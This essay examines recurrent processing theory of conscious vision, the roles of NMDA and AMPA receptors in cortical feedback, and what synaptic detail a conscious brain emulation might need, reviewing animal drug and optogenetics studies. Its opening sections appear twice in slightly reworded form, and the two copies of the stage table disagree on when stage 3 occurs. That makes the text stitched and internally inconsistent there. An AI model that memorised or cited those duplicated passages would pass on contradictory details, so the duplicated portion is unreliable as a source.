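# NMDA receptors, cortical feedback and the synaptic detail a conscious brain emulation would need

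## Recurrent processing, two glutamate receptors and brain emulation

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a theory of conscious vision that Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, based on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. It holds that a visual representation is conscious when neurons in visual areas exchange signals in loops, and that a single pass of signals from the eye up through the cortex stays unconscious however far it gets. Later experiments linked these loops to the NMDA receptor, a protein through which neurons respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. If conscious vision depends on the loops, and the loops depend on NMDA receptors, a computer emulation of a brain may need to model those receptors to be conscious, or looping connections may be enough.

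The case for modeling the receptors looks short:

1. Conscious seeing requires recurrent processing in visual cortex.
2. In the brain, recurrent processing requires working NMDA receptors.
3. Therefore an emulation that sees consciously must model NMDA receptors.

The conclusion does not follow from the two stated premises, because they concern brains made of cells and it concerns a program. The argument also needs the premise that nothing simpler than a model of the receptor could do in a program what the receptor does in the loops. That premise is doubtful, and the two stated ones are not settled either.

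### The sweep and the loops

The visual areas of the cortex form a rough hierarchy. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is at the bottom, and each of its neurons responds to simple features, such as the tilt of a line, within a small patch of the image called its receptive field. Neurons in higher areas cover larger patches and respond to shapes, objects or faces. When a new image reaches the eye, activity travels up this hierarchy in what is called the feedforward sweep. According to *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (Lamme, 2006), the sweep takes about 10 milliseconds per level, so within 100 to 150 milliseconds some information about the image has reached the whole brain, which is already preparing motor responses. The sweep carries enough detail for a face-selective neuron to distinguish faces with its first spikes.

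Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, pointed out that the tuning of cortical neurons keeps changing after the sweep has passed, as signals arrive through feedback and horizontal connections. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal (or lateral) connections run between neurons of the same area. "Recurrent processing" covers both. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, use the joint term because nobody has fully separated the two contributions. The word "feedback" in the opening question is therefore a little loose, since much of the evidence concerns recurrent processing, and horizontal connections may account for some part of any effect.

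In monkey V1, recurrent signals appear after roughly 100 milliseconds. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that activity after that point was selectively weaker when the animal failed to see a stimulus. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, trained classifiers to read features of an image from the electroencephalogram (EEG) in people. Classification of local contrast, their marker of the feedforward sweep, peaked 86 milliseconds after the image appeared. Classification of the alignment of separate line elements, which they attribute mainly to horizontal connections, peaked at 242 milliseconds, and that of an illusory triangle, which they attribute to feedback, peaked at 273. These times mark peaks, not onsets, and feedforward and recurrent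 processing overlap in time, so a signal's timing is only a rough guide to its origin.

### Lamme's four stages

Lamme gives the fullest recent statement of the theory in his part of *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), where proponents of five theories set out their positions. He classifies visual processing by its depth and by whether it is purely feedforward or recurrent. Attention determines the depth, meaning whether activity stays in visual areas or extends to the frontal regions that serve cognition, action and report.

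| | Feedforward only (unconscious) | Recurrent (conscious) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow: visual areas | Stage 1: neurons extract features such as color, motion and orientation, until about 100 ms | Stage 3: higher and lower visual areas interact, from about 200 ms; features combine into organized objects ("seeing") |
| Deep: frontal areas too | Stage 2: the sweep reaches frontal motor areas, at about 200 ms, and can prepare or inhibit actions | Stage 4: loops span much of the brain, allowing working memory and report ("knowing") |

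Consciousness begins, on this view, at stage 3, with local loops in visual cortex. (Lamme published a different list of four stages in 2020, which sorts stimuli by visibility and attention. Its numbers do not match these.)

There is fairly strong evidence that feedforward processing alone is not conscious, however deep into the brain it reaches. Neurons still respond to simple and complex features in anesthetized animals and in people who can't see an image because of masking, a technique in which a second image follows the first so closely that the first becomes invisible. Masked faces still activate a face-selective region of the cortex, and unseen stimuli can trigger frontal mechanisms that restrain an action. In contrast, Lamme and collaborators found recurrent signals in awake animals but not in anesthetized ones, and with visible stimuli but not with masked ones.

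Choosing stage 3 over stage 4 is harder, because people can report only what has reached stage 4. Lamme relies on cases where recurrent processing occurs without a report. In one experiment, adding trials on which no figure appeared made a monkey more cautious about reporting one. Recurrent signals in V1 then also occurred on trials where the monkey failed to report a figure that was there. In a human experiment, people attended to a stream of letters while textured squares appeared around it. Half of them said afterwards that they had seen no squares, but their visual areas had still produced recurrent signals. Lamme thinks they may have seen the squares without remembering them. One could equally say that the recurrent processing occurred and nobody saw anything, and Lamme grants that behavior alone cannot settle the question.

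Lamme's case rests partly on comparing recurrence with frontal activation. People have experiences they can report when recurrent loops span visual and frontal areas, but masking experiments show that frontal activation without loops produces no experience. Lamme concludes that recurrence must be what matters. I doubt this will persuade many opponents, because the same facts fit the view that experience requires both loops and frontal involvement.

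## Recurrent processing, two glutamate receptors and brain emulation

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a theory of conscious vision that Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, based on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. It holds that a visual representation is conscious when neurons in visual areas exchange signals in loops, and that signals that make only a single pass from the eye up through the cortex stay unconscious, however far they get. Later experiments linked these loops to the NMDA receptor, a protein through which neurons respond to the transmitter glutamate. If conscious vision depends on the loops, and the loops depend on NMDA receptors, a computer emulation of a conscious brain might have to model those receptors, or it might be enough for its connections to form loops.

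The case for modeling the receptors looks short:

1. Conscious seeing requires recurrent processing in visual cortex.
2. In the brain, recurrent processing requires working NMDA receptors.
3. Therefore an emulation that sees consciously must model NMDA receptors.

The conclusion does not follow from the two stated premises, because they are about brains made of cells and it is about a program. The argument also needs the assumption that a program must model the receptor, and could not use something simpler to do the receptor's job in the feedback loops. That assumption is doubtful, and the stated premises are not settled either.

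### The sweep and the loops

The visual areas of the cortex form a rough hierarchy. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is at the bottom. Each neuron there responds to simple features, such as the tilt of a line, in a small patch of the image called its receptive field. Neurons in higher areas cover larger patches and respond to shapes, objects or faces. When a new image reaches the eye, activity runs up this hierarchy in what is called the feedforward sweep. Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, estimates that each level takes about 10 milliseconds, so within 100 to 150 milliseconds the whole brain has received some information about the image and motor responses are already being prepared. Even the first spikes of a face-selective neuron during this sweep distinguish faces.

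Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, pointed out that the tuning of cortical neurons keeps changing after the sweep, as signals arrive through feedback and horizontal connections. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal (or lateral) connections run between neurons of the same area. "Recurrent processing" covers both. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, use the joint term because nobody has fully separated the two contributions. The opening question refers only to feedback, which is a little imprecise, because part of any effect on recurrent processing may come from horizontal connections.

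Recurrent signals appear in monkey V1 after roughly 100 milliseconds. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that activity after this point was selectively weaker when the animal failed to see a stimulus. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, trained classifiers to identify image features from human electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings. Classification of local contrast, their marker of the feedforward sweep, peaked 86 milliseconds after the image appeared. Classification of the alignment of separate line elements, which they attribute mainly to horizontal connections, peaked at 242 milliseconds, and that of an illusory triangle, which they attribute to feedback, peaked at 273. These EEG times are peaks, not onsets, and the two kinds of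 processing overlap, so a signal's timing is only a rough guide to its origin.

### Lamme's four stages

Lamme describes a recent version of the theory in his part of *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), where proponents of five theories of consciousness set out their positions. He sorts visual processing along two axes. The first is depth, meaning whether activity stays in visual areas or extends to the frontal regions that serve cognition, action and report. Attention governs depth. The second is whether processing is purely feedforward or recurrent.

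| | Feedforward only (unconscious) | Recurrent (conscious) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow: visual areas | Stage 1: neurons extract features such as color, motion and orientation, until about 100 ms | Stage 3: higher and lower visual areas interact, at around the same time as stage 2; features combine into organized objects ("seeing") |
| Deep: frontal areas too | Stage 2: the sweep reaches frontal motor areas, at about 200 ms, and can prepare or inhibit actions | Stage 4: loops span much of the brain, allowing working memory and report ("knowing") |

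Consciousness begins, on this view, at stage 3, with local loops in visual cortex. (Lamme published a different list of four stages in 2020, which sorts stimuli by visibility and attention. Its numbers do not match these.)

The evidence that feedforward processing alone is not conscious, however deep it goes, is fairly strong. Neurons in anesthetized animals still respond to simple and complex features. Visual areas also respond to images made invisible by masking, in which a second image follows the first very closely. Masked faces still activate a face-selective region of the cortex, and unseen stimuli can even trigger frontal mechanisms that restrain an action. By contrast, Lamme and collaborators found recurrent signals in awake animals but not in anesthetized ones, and with visible stimuli but not with masked ones.

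Choosing stage 3 over stage 4 is harder, because people can report only what has reached stage 4. Lamme relies on cases where recurrent signals occurred without a report. When experimenters made a monkey more cautious by adding trials on which no figure appeared, recurrent signals in V1 also occurred on trials where the animal failed to report a figure that was present. In a human experiment, people attended to a stream of letters while textured squares appeared around it. Half of them said afterwards that they had seen no squares, yet their visual areas had produced recurrent signals. Lamme thinks they may have seen the squares and kept no memory of them. It is equally possible that the signals occurred without these people seeing the squares, and Lamme grants that behavior alone cannot decide between the two explanations.

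To Lamme, recurrence seems to be what matters for experience, partly because people have experiences they can report when loops span visual and frontal areas, but have no experience when frontal areas are activated without loops, as in masking. This argument is weaker than it seems, since the same facts fit the view that experience requires both loops and frontal involvement. Lamme's other argument, in Mudrik and colleagues, is that we consciously see one organized scene rather than separate colors, edges and categories. On this argument, local loops produce that organization by grouping features and separating objects from their surroundings, and frontal areas add nothing to it.

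Stanislas Dehaene, who defends the rival global neuronal workspace theory, responds in the same paper with recordings from monkeys that watched for a faint dot. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkey reported the dot, but prefrontal neurons responded strongly only when it did. Lamme concedes that the dispute becomes "almost a matter of taste", because the two sides define consciousness differently. The dispute matters less to the receptor question than one might expect, because stage 4 is also recurrent, and someone who places consciousness there still has to ask which receptors the longer loops rely on.

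### Two receptors at one synapse

Most excitatory signals in the cortex pass between neurons at glutamate synapses. When the sending neuron fires, its terminal releases glutamate into a narrow gap. The glutamate binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. These receptors are channels that open and let positively charged ions in. The inside of a resting neuron is at around −70 millivolts, and the incoming charge makes it less negative. This change is called depolarization, and enough of it makes the receiving neuron fire.

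The AMPA receptor is the simpler of the two that matter here. It opens when glutamate binds, whatever the voltage of the cell, and its current decays within a few milliseconds. The NMDA receptor also binds glutamate, but at the resting voltage a magnesium ion plugs its channel and almost no current flows. Once other inputs have depolarized the cell, the magnesium comes out and the channel conducts. Its current then fades slowly, with a decay time of about 100 milliseconds according to Noorman and colleagues. (The equations for both currents can wait.)

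NMDA channels also let in a good deal of calcium, whereas most AMPA channels on the cortex's excitatory cells let in very little. Inside the cell, calcium starts chemical reactions that can strengthen or weaken the synapse, partly by adding or removing AMPA receptors. This change in strength is called synaptic plasticity. The NMDA channel conducts only when glutamate arrives at a cell that is already depolarized, so calcium enters through it only when both cells are active together.

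These properties suggested that the two receptors have different roles. The fast AMPA current suits a feedforward sweep that spends 10 milliseconds on each level. The NMDA current is slow and flows only in depolarized cells, so feedback that relied on it would amplify neurons the image has already excited and have little effect on silent ones. Noorman and colleagues draw from the animal work the hypothesis that feedforward connections end on synapses especially rich in AMPA receptors, and feedback connections on synapses rich in NMDA receptors.

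"Rich in" is as strong as the wording should be, because AMPA and NMDA receptors commonly occur at the same synapse. *Laminar circuit organization and response modulation in mouse visual cortex* reports that, in slices of mouse V1, AMPA receptors dominated the flow of excitation through the local circuit, while NMDA receptors modulated its timing and spread. Lamme also does not make NMDA receptors part of recurrent processing theory (RPT). In 2006 he listed them under outstanding questions, and the 2025 summary of RPT lists their selective activation by recurrent processing only as a possibility.

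### Figure-ground modulation

To test any of this, experimenters need a signal that comes from the feedback loops and not from the feedforward sweep. Most use one kind of picture to get it. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) describes the standard version, a screen full of short line segments that all tilt the same way except in one square region, where they tilt the other way. People see a textured square on a textured background.

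When a V1 neuron's receptive field lies in the middle of the square, it contains line segments but no border, because in monkeys the field spans about one degree of visual angle and the figure about four. On other trials the square is elsewhere, and the same receptive field falls on the background. The experimenter swaps the two tilts from trial to trial, so the field contains, on average, the same lines in both conditions, and the neuron's first response is about the same. Later, the neuron fires more if its receptive field falls on the figure. This extra, delayed firing is called figure-ground modulation, and researchers measure it by subtracting the response to background from the response to figure. Since nothing inside the receptive field distinguishes the two conditions, the difference has to come from neurons that cover other parts of the image.

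In *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse*, Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018) summarize how V1 responds to a figure on a background. The initial input excites V1 mainly through AMPA receptors. Extra activity then appears along the border between figure and background, and later fills the figure's interior. This filling-in relies on feedback from higher areas and on NMDA receptors. The last claim rests largely on *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*, in which Roelfsema and colleagues (2012) applied blockers of each receptor in monkeys.

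In one variant of their experiment, Schnabel and colleagues covered the receptive field with a plain gray disc. The neurons still gave a figural response, even though their receptive fields contained no texture. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback only amplifies existing activity. An NMDA channel in a resting cell passes almost no current, so either some other input must have depolarized these neurons first, or AMPA receptors carried part of the recurrent signal.

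Figure-ground modulation tracks visibility quite well. Lamme reports that masking abolishes it, while the neurons' response to the tilt of the lines survives. But the modulation is a measure of recurrent processing, and treating it as a measure of experience too requires accepting the argument for stage 3. A drug that removes the modulation has disturbed recurrent processing, but this alone doesn't show that the animal has stopped seeing the square.

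### What an emulation might have to keep

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to copy a particular brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its behavior and mental functions. Its builders would map the brain's neurons and connections, turn the map into a model and run it. Because they cannot include everything, they must choose how much biological detail to represent. A simple model treats each synapse as a generic connection with a weight and perhaps a delay. A more detailed model gives each synapse separate AMPA and NMDA currents, and a still more detailed one could represent individual molecules. Even the simple model has loops, because the map includes feedback and horizontal connections. If RPT requires only that signals travel in loops, generic connections already satisfy it.

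If it requires more, it might require any of three things. One is receptor kinetics, meaning how quickly the current rises and decays and how it depends on voltage. A programmer can write these as equations, though simulating them takes more computation. Another is plasticity. Lamme argued in 2006 that recurrent processing triggers synaptic change, which might suggest that an emulation with fixed weights lacks something conscious vision has. A program can include kinetics or plasticity without the other. A model synapse can have a slow, voltage-dependent current and a fixed weight, or a changing weight and no NMDA-like current.

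The remaining candidate is the receptor protein itself, rather than its effects. No program contains this protein, so if conscious seeing required it, adding detail to the model would not help, and no emulation on an ordinary computer would see consciously.

Drug experiments do not easily separate the effects of the NMDA receptor's slow current from those of its calcium entry. An NMDA antagonist, a drug that blocks the receptor or reduces its action, interferes with both by acting on the receptor molecule, whose importance is also in question. If figure-ground modulation then shrinks, the loss alone does not show which of these the loops relied on.

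## Blocking AMPA and NMDA receptors in the visual cortex of animals

The most direct evidence about the receptors behind recurrent processing comes from experiments in monkeys that released a receptor blocker inside V1 and recorded from nearby neurons. A drug released from a fine pipette acts mostly on the tissue around the tip, so any change in the neurons there probably comes from local receptors. Ketamine or memantine given systemically reaches the whole brain, so a change in V1 may begin elsewhere.

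Roelfsema and colleagues applied drugs in this way in awake macaques that viewed figure-ground displays. Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues, who ran a related experiment soon afterwards, describe the earlier set-up in *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1* (2013). It used an electrode with contacts in all the layers of V1 and a single pressure injection at the border between layers 4 and 5.

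The researchers measured how three antagonists changed figure-ground modulation and the visual response, which is driven by feedforward input. CNQX blocks AMPA receptors and the closely related kainate receptors. APV competes with glutamate for its binding site on NMDA receptors. Ifenprodil blocks only NMDA receptors that contain the NR2B subunit.

| Drug | Receptors it blocks | Visual response | Figure-ground modulation |
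|---|---|---|---|
| CNQX | AMPA (and kainate) | Strongly reduced | Unchanged |
| APV | NMDA | Slightly reduced | Reduced |
| Ifenprodil | NMDA with the NR2B subunit | Increased | Reduced |

The NMDA blockers cannot have reduced figure-ground modulation simply by lowering activity in general. The modulation is a difference between two firing rates, so a drug could shrink it just by making neurons less responsive, without acting on recurrent signals in particular. But CNQX made the neurons much less responsive and left the modulation unchanged, while ifenprodil weakened the modulation even though it made the neurons more responsive.

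It is odd that CNQX did not weaken the modulation too, because it blocks AMPA receptors, which supply much of the depolarization that NMDA channels need. Perhaps enough AMPA receptors escaped the drug, since CNQX reduced the visual response without abolishing it. Or the depolarization may have come from a source that CNQX does not affect. In the prefrontal cortex, acetylcholine provides it through its own receptors, according to *Core Differences in Synaptic Signaling Between Primary Visual and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2018). Whether anything similar happens in V1 during figure-ground modulation is an open question, and the answer matters for writing equations for these synapses.

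### The NR2B subunit

An NMDA receptor consists of four protein subunits. In the adult cortex, two are usually NR1 and the others are mostly NR2A or NR2B. Receptors with NR2B close more slowly than those with NR2A, so their current lasts longer. Yang and colleagues note that in rodents, NR2B becomes less evident in V1 as the animal matures, and NR2A takes its place.

APV blocks NMDA receptors with either subunit, while ifenprodil blocks only those containing NR2B. Both drugs reduced the modulation, so NR2B receptors must contribute to it. Their opposite effects on the visual response are harder to explain. APV lowered the response slightly, which suggests that NMDA receptors as a whole add a little to ordinary excitation. Ifenprodil raised it, so NR2B receptors seem, on balance, to reduce the response.

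An NMDA receptor excites the cell it sits on, so it can restrain a neuron's firing only indirectly, most obviously through inhibitory cells. If NR2B receptors help to excite neurons that inhibit their neighbors, blocking these receptors would reduce that inhibition. APV would also reduce it, but would remove some of the neighbors' direct excitation through NR2A receptors as well, and the lost excitation would slightly outweigh the reduced inhibition. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it.

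Yang and colleagues got a conflicting result with a different NR2B blocker, Ro25-6981. They applied it to V1 neurons in two macaques that watched small black and white shapes flash in and around the receptive field. Low doses had no effect on the visual response. Higher doses reduced it to about 62 percent of its normal size across 20 neurons, and no dose range raised it.

The delivery method might explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used iontophoresis, in which a weak electric current carries charged drug molecules out of the pipette. It affects a smaller volume than a pressure injection, so an injection could reach more of the surrounding inhibitory cells. Some NR2B receptors are also on the sending side of the synapse, and work on rat V1 that Yang and colleagues cite suggests that blocking those reduces glutamate release, which would lower the response. An NR2B blocker can therefore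 raise or lower firing, and the balance may depend on how much tissue it reaches. The increase after ifenprodil is best treated as a finding about one drug under one set of conditions. The loss of modulation is better supported, because APV produced it too.

### From the receptor to the feedback synapse

Figure-ground modulation depends on feedback, and NMDA blockers reduce it. We can conclude from this that feedback connections signal through NMDA receptors only if the modulation itself comes from higher areas and the NMDA receptors it needs are at the synapses where feedback arrives.

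The best causal evidence on the origin of the modulation comes from mice. Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off within milliseconds. When they silenced V1 only during the delayed phase of its response, the mice could no longer separate figures from the background properly, even though the first burst of activity had already passed through V1. Higher visual areas also responded more strongly to figures, and silencing these areas reduced the modulation in V1.

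Silencing areas with light reduced the modulation but did not abolish it. The remainder might come from horizontal connections within V1 or from feedback from areas that the light did not silence. Roelfsema is also an author of this study, so the monkey and mouse results do not come from independent groups. *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* describes a separate experiment, with recordings from six mice, that supports the same conclusion using a different stimulus. Inhibiting two higher visual areas showed that feedback from them modulates how V1 neurons respond to illusory brightness.

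Mice are an imperfect model of figure-ground perception in monkeys. Schnabel and colleagues showed that mice can detect a figure whose lines tilt differently from the background, even when its size or position changes. But *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice did badly when a figure's texture moved in the opposite direction to its background. With natural textures, they memorized the individual patterns, whereas macaques, humans and even mouse lemurs could use the motion whatever the texture. The mouse results are therefore good evidence that feedback contributes to modulation by tilted lines, the display that matters for the drug experiment, but weaker evidence for claims about figure-ground perception in general.

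The location of the receptors is a harder problem, because a drug released near the electrode reaches every synapse there, including feedback synapses, horizontal ones, synapses between neighboring cells, and synapses on inhibitory neurons. RPT counts horizontal connections as recurrent, so the drug's effect on them complicates only the narrower claim about feedback.

Kirchberger and colleagues recorded from two classes of inhibitory neurons in V1. Cells that produce the peptide VIP were more active when a figure covered their receptive field than when the background did, while cells that produce the peptide somatostatin were less active. Somatostatin cells inhibit pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, so pyramidal cells fire more when somatostatin cells are less active. Silencing the VIP cells reduced figure-ground modulation. At least part of the extra firing in mice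 thus comes from reduced inhibition.

*Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1* reports a similar pattern when a plain gray disc covered the receptive field. The responses began late, were strongest in the layers that receive feedback, and were particularly strong in VIP cells. They were also stronger when the disc looked like an object in front of the background than when it looked like a hole.

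This suggests another explanation for the drug results. Feedback might excite VIP cells through NMDA receptors, and pyramidal cells mostly through AMPA receptors or hardly at all. An NMDA blocker would then reduce the modulation without acting on any feedback synapses on the recorded neurons. Inhibitory cells certainly have working NMDA receptors. In mouse V1, *Contrasting roles for parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory neurons* found that one form of visual learning needs the NMDA receptors on a third class of inhibitory cell, the parvalbumin cells. *Dendritic NMDA receptors in parvalbumin neurons enable strong and stable neuronal assemblies* measured a peak NMDA current about 0.7 times the peak AMPA current at synapses from pyramidal cells onto parvalbumin cells. That is a large NMDA current, although the measurements came from the hippocampus, not visual cortex.

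Feedback can even have a net suppressive effect. In *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, researchers used light to excite groups of neurons in a higher visual area of the mouse while imaging the upper dendrites of V1 cells (dendrites are the branches where a neuron receives most of its input). On average, calcium signals in the dendrites fell. The researchers concluded that suppression by feedback is dense and unspecific, and that facilitation may be sparse.

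However, feedback does not act only through inhibitory cells. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021), in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, traced connections in macaques with viruses that cross a single synapse and found that V1 neurons projecting to area V2 receive direct feedback from V2. The simplest version of the NMDA hypothesis, in which feedback reaches the same cells that carry the feedforward signal, is therefore anatomically possible in macaques. The tracing did not identify the receptors at these synapses.

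Another possibility, which is difficult to exclude, is that feedback reaches V1 entirely through AMPA receptors and makes the "figure" neurons fire very slightly more. Those neurons excite one another through local synapses, where the slow NMDA current could build the small difference into a large one. An NMDA blocker would then abolish most of the modulation even if the feedback synapses did not need NMDA receptors. A late, NMDA-dependent signal is also not necessarily feedback. In young anesthetized rats, feedforward signals from layer 4 to the layers above it use both receptors, with AMPA receptors responsible for the early part of the sensory response and NMDA receptors for the late part. The experiment by Roelfsema and colleagues shows that NMDA receptors in V1 are needed for full figure-ground modulation, but it does not show whether they receive the feedback signal or amplify it after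 it has arrived.

### Attention as a second test

If feedback in general relied on NMDA receptors, blocking them should also eliminate other effects of feedback on V1. Attention is a natural test, because its influence on V1 is widely thought to come from higher areas. Herrero and colleagues expected blocking NMDA receptors to eliminate the effects of attention in V1, but attention still changed firing rates there.

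The researchers trained two macaques to keep their eyes on a central point. A cue showed the monkey which of two places to attend to, and then a bar appeared in each place, one of them inside the receptive field of the recorded neuron. The monkey had to respond when the center of the attended bar became brighter and ignore a change in the other bar. The researchers recorded 451 neurons, of which 221 were stable and active enough to analyze. They released APV, CNQX or NMDA (the chemical the receptor is named after) by iontophoresis from pipettes 20 to 40 micrometers away from the neuron. They analyzed firing from 200 to 500 milliseconds after the bars appeared, well after the feedforward sweep.

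Attention to the receptive field made the neurons fire more. Both blockers reduced firing overall, CNQX slightly more than APV. But neither changed the size of the attentional increase, which the researchers expressed as an index:

(rate when attending − rate when not attending) / (rate when attending + rate when not attending)

Part of the conflict with the figure-ground result may come from how the effect of attention is calculated. If a neuron fires 24 spikes per second with attention and 20 without, and a drug halves both rates to 12 and 10, the index stays the same but the difference shrinks from 4 spikes per second to 2. Someone who measured the effect of attention by subtraction could say that APV had weakened it. That would bring the APV results of the two studies closer together but wouldn't fully reconcile them, because CNQX would also have shrunk the attentional difference, whereas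 it left figure-ground modulation intact. Under either calculation, attentional increases in firing rate don't show the clean separation between the two receptors that figure-ground modulation did.

Herrero and colleagues suggest two explanations. The injection in the figure-ground experiment was centered on layers 4 and 5, so an effect in the upper layers might have been passed on from below. In their experiment, the drugs acted close to the recorded cell. Alternatively, figure-ground signals and attention may use different types of feedback connection. Herrero and colleagues had shown earlier that the attentional increase in V1 depends on acetylcholine.

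NMDA receptors did matter to other effects of attention. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and attention normally reduces this variation. The usual measure is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. Under APV, attention no longer reduced the Fano factor. Under CNQX, the reduction was also no longer significant, though this result was less clear. CNQX also made responses more variable whether or not the animal was attending.

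The results for pairs of neurons distinguish the roles of the two receptors more clearly. Neighboring neurons tend to fluctuate together, so averaging over them removes less noise than if they fluctuated independently. Attention reduces these shared fluctuations, known as noise correlations. Blocking NMDA receptors with APV abolished this reduction. Blocking AMPA receptors with CNQX raised the correlations overall, making the signal noisier, but attention still reduced them.

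The researchers deliberately kept the doses low, because they could not have studied attention in silenced cells. A higher dose might also have affected the attentional increase in firing. But the same low dose abolished attention's effects on variability and correlation, so too little of the drug reaching the receptors is not a very convincing explanation for why the increase in firing was unaffected.

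If attention reaches V1 through feedback, then feedback can raise firing rates there even while a drug blocks many of V1's NMDA receptors. This counts against the general claim that recurrent processing requires NMDA receptors, but not against the narrower claim about figure-ground modulation. The narrower claim matters more to RPT, which ties conscious seeing to the organization of a scene rather than to attention.

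The form of the effect also does not reliably identify the receptor. *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses* (Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues, 2026) compared feedforward and feedback activity between V1 and a higher area in mice. Feedforward activity was linked more to additive changes in the receiving neurons, and feedback activity more to multiplicative changes, which scale up an existing response. One would expect multiplicative changes from a channel that conducts only in depolarized cells. But acetylcholine also produces them in visual cortex, as Yang and colleagues point out, and it acts through different receptors.

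### Do feedback synapses have more NMDA receptors?

The most direct test would compare the synapses themselves rather than the behavior of whole circuits. Researchers can make neurons in one area produce a light-sensitive channel, cut a brain slice containing the area those neurons project to, and record from a cell there while light activates only the fibers from the first area. Near the cell's resting voltage, they measure almost only AMPA current. At a positive voltage, with a drug blocking AMPA receptors, they measure only the NMDA current. Dividing the NMDA current by the AMPA current gives a ratio for that pathway.

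*Hierarchical organization of long-range circuits in the olfactory cortices* reports NMDA to AMPA ratios for three connected areas that process smell, from lowest to highest: the anterior piriform cortex, the posterior piriform cortex and the lateral entorhinal cortex. The ratio was higher where fibers from the posterior piriform cortex ran down to the anterior piriform cortex than where they ran up to the entorhinal cortex or stayed within their own area. Feedback from the entorhinal cortex to the anterior piriform cortex also had a high ratio.

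Both of these pathways end in the anterior piriform cortex, but the difference is unlikely to arise simply because cells there have more NMDA receptors at all their synapses. If it did, fibers that began in the anterior piriform cortex should have shown a higher ratio at their local synapses than at those in the two higher areas, but the ratios did not differ. Feedback synapses here do seem richer in NMDA receptors than feedforward ones, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the olfactory cortex is older and simpler than the visual cortex, so the result may not apply to vision.

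The evidence from slices of visual cortex is older and less specific. In *Patterns of synaptic activity in forward and feedback pathways*, Domenici, Harding and Burkhalter (1995) stimulated the connections running in each direction between V1 and a higher area in the rat. Both pathways excited their targets through glutamate receptors. Feedforward fibers gave strong input to layer 4, while feedback fibers largely bypassed it and supplied the layers above and below, much as long horizontal connections within V1 do.

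Responses to feedforward input began and peaked slightly earlier than responses to feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. If feedback synapses had only NMDA receptors, feedback should have been clearly slower, or nearly absent in resting cells. The similar timing suggests that feedback synapses in the rat have a good number of AMPA receptors too. These results give little indication of the ratio between the two receptors, because the drug that Domenici and colleagues used, kynurenic acid, blocks both.

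In *Receptor architecture of the macaque lateral geniculate nucleus*, Saito, Rapan and colleagues (2026) used radioactive molecules that bind to particular receptors to measure 15 receptor types, layer by layer, in the V1 of three macaques. Layer 4 had a lower density of AMPA receptors and a higher density of NMDA receptors than layer 6. A simple version of the division of labor would predict the opposite, many AMPA receptors and relatively few NMDA receptors in layer 4, because input from the eyes arrives mainly there.

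This fits poorly with the simple version but doesn't refute it. The method counts all the receptors in a layer, regardless of which cells they belong to or which fibers end on them, so it can't show which pathways use those receptors. Layer 4 also contains a great many local synapses.

The hypothesis therefore has support from one pathway-specific comparison in olfactory cortex, but no equally direct support in vision. Herrero and colleagues wrote in 2013 that feedback "has been proposed" to end on synapses rich in NMDA receptors, and that is still a fair description for the visual cortex. If the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors does differ between feedforward and feedback connections, an emulation built from a wiring diagram that records only which neurons connect would miss that difference. A modeler could use one standard synapse throughout if the ratio is much the same everywhere.

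### V1 and the prefrontal cortex

The roles of AMPA and NMDA receptors differ between areas of the cortex. Yang and colleagues compared V1 with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that keeps information in mind after a stimulus has gone. They recorded 108 neurons in V1, using drugs that earlier experiments had applied to prefrontal neurons.

In V1, low doses of CNQX cut the visual response to about 59 percent of normal. Low doses of MK-801, which blocks NMDA receptors in general, had no significant effect, but higher doses cut the response to 54 percent. NMDA receptors therefore contribute to ordinary visual firing in V1. It is hard to tell how much of this contribution is feedforward, because the researchers counted spikes from 50 to 200 milliseconds after each stimulus, a window that includes both the feedforward sweep and the beginning of recurrent processing.

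The prefrontal neurons of most interest were Delay cells, which fire while a monkey remembers where a brief cue appeared and can keep firing for 10 to 20 seconds with nothing on the screen. Their sensitivity was the opposite of that in V1. A low dose of the NR2B blocker sharply reduced their firing, while CNQX reduced it only slightly. In V1, the same dose of the NR2B blocker left the response essentially unchanged, at 104 percent of normal. Comparing one drug across two areas is more reliable than comparing CNQX with an NMDA blocker within one area, because researchers state these doses as the current that drives the drug out of the pipette, and equal currents do not block equal shares of two different receptors.

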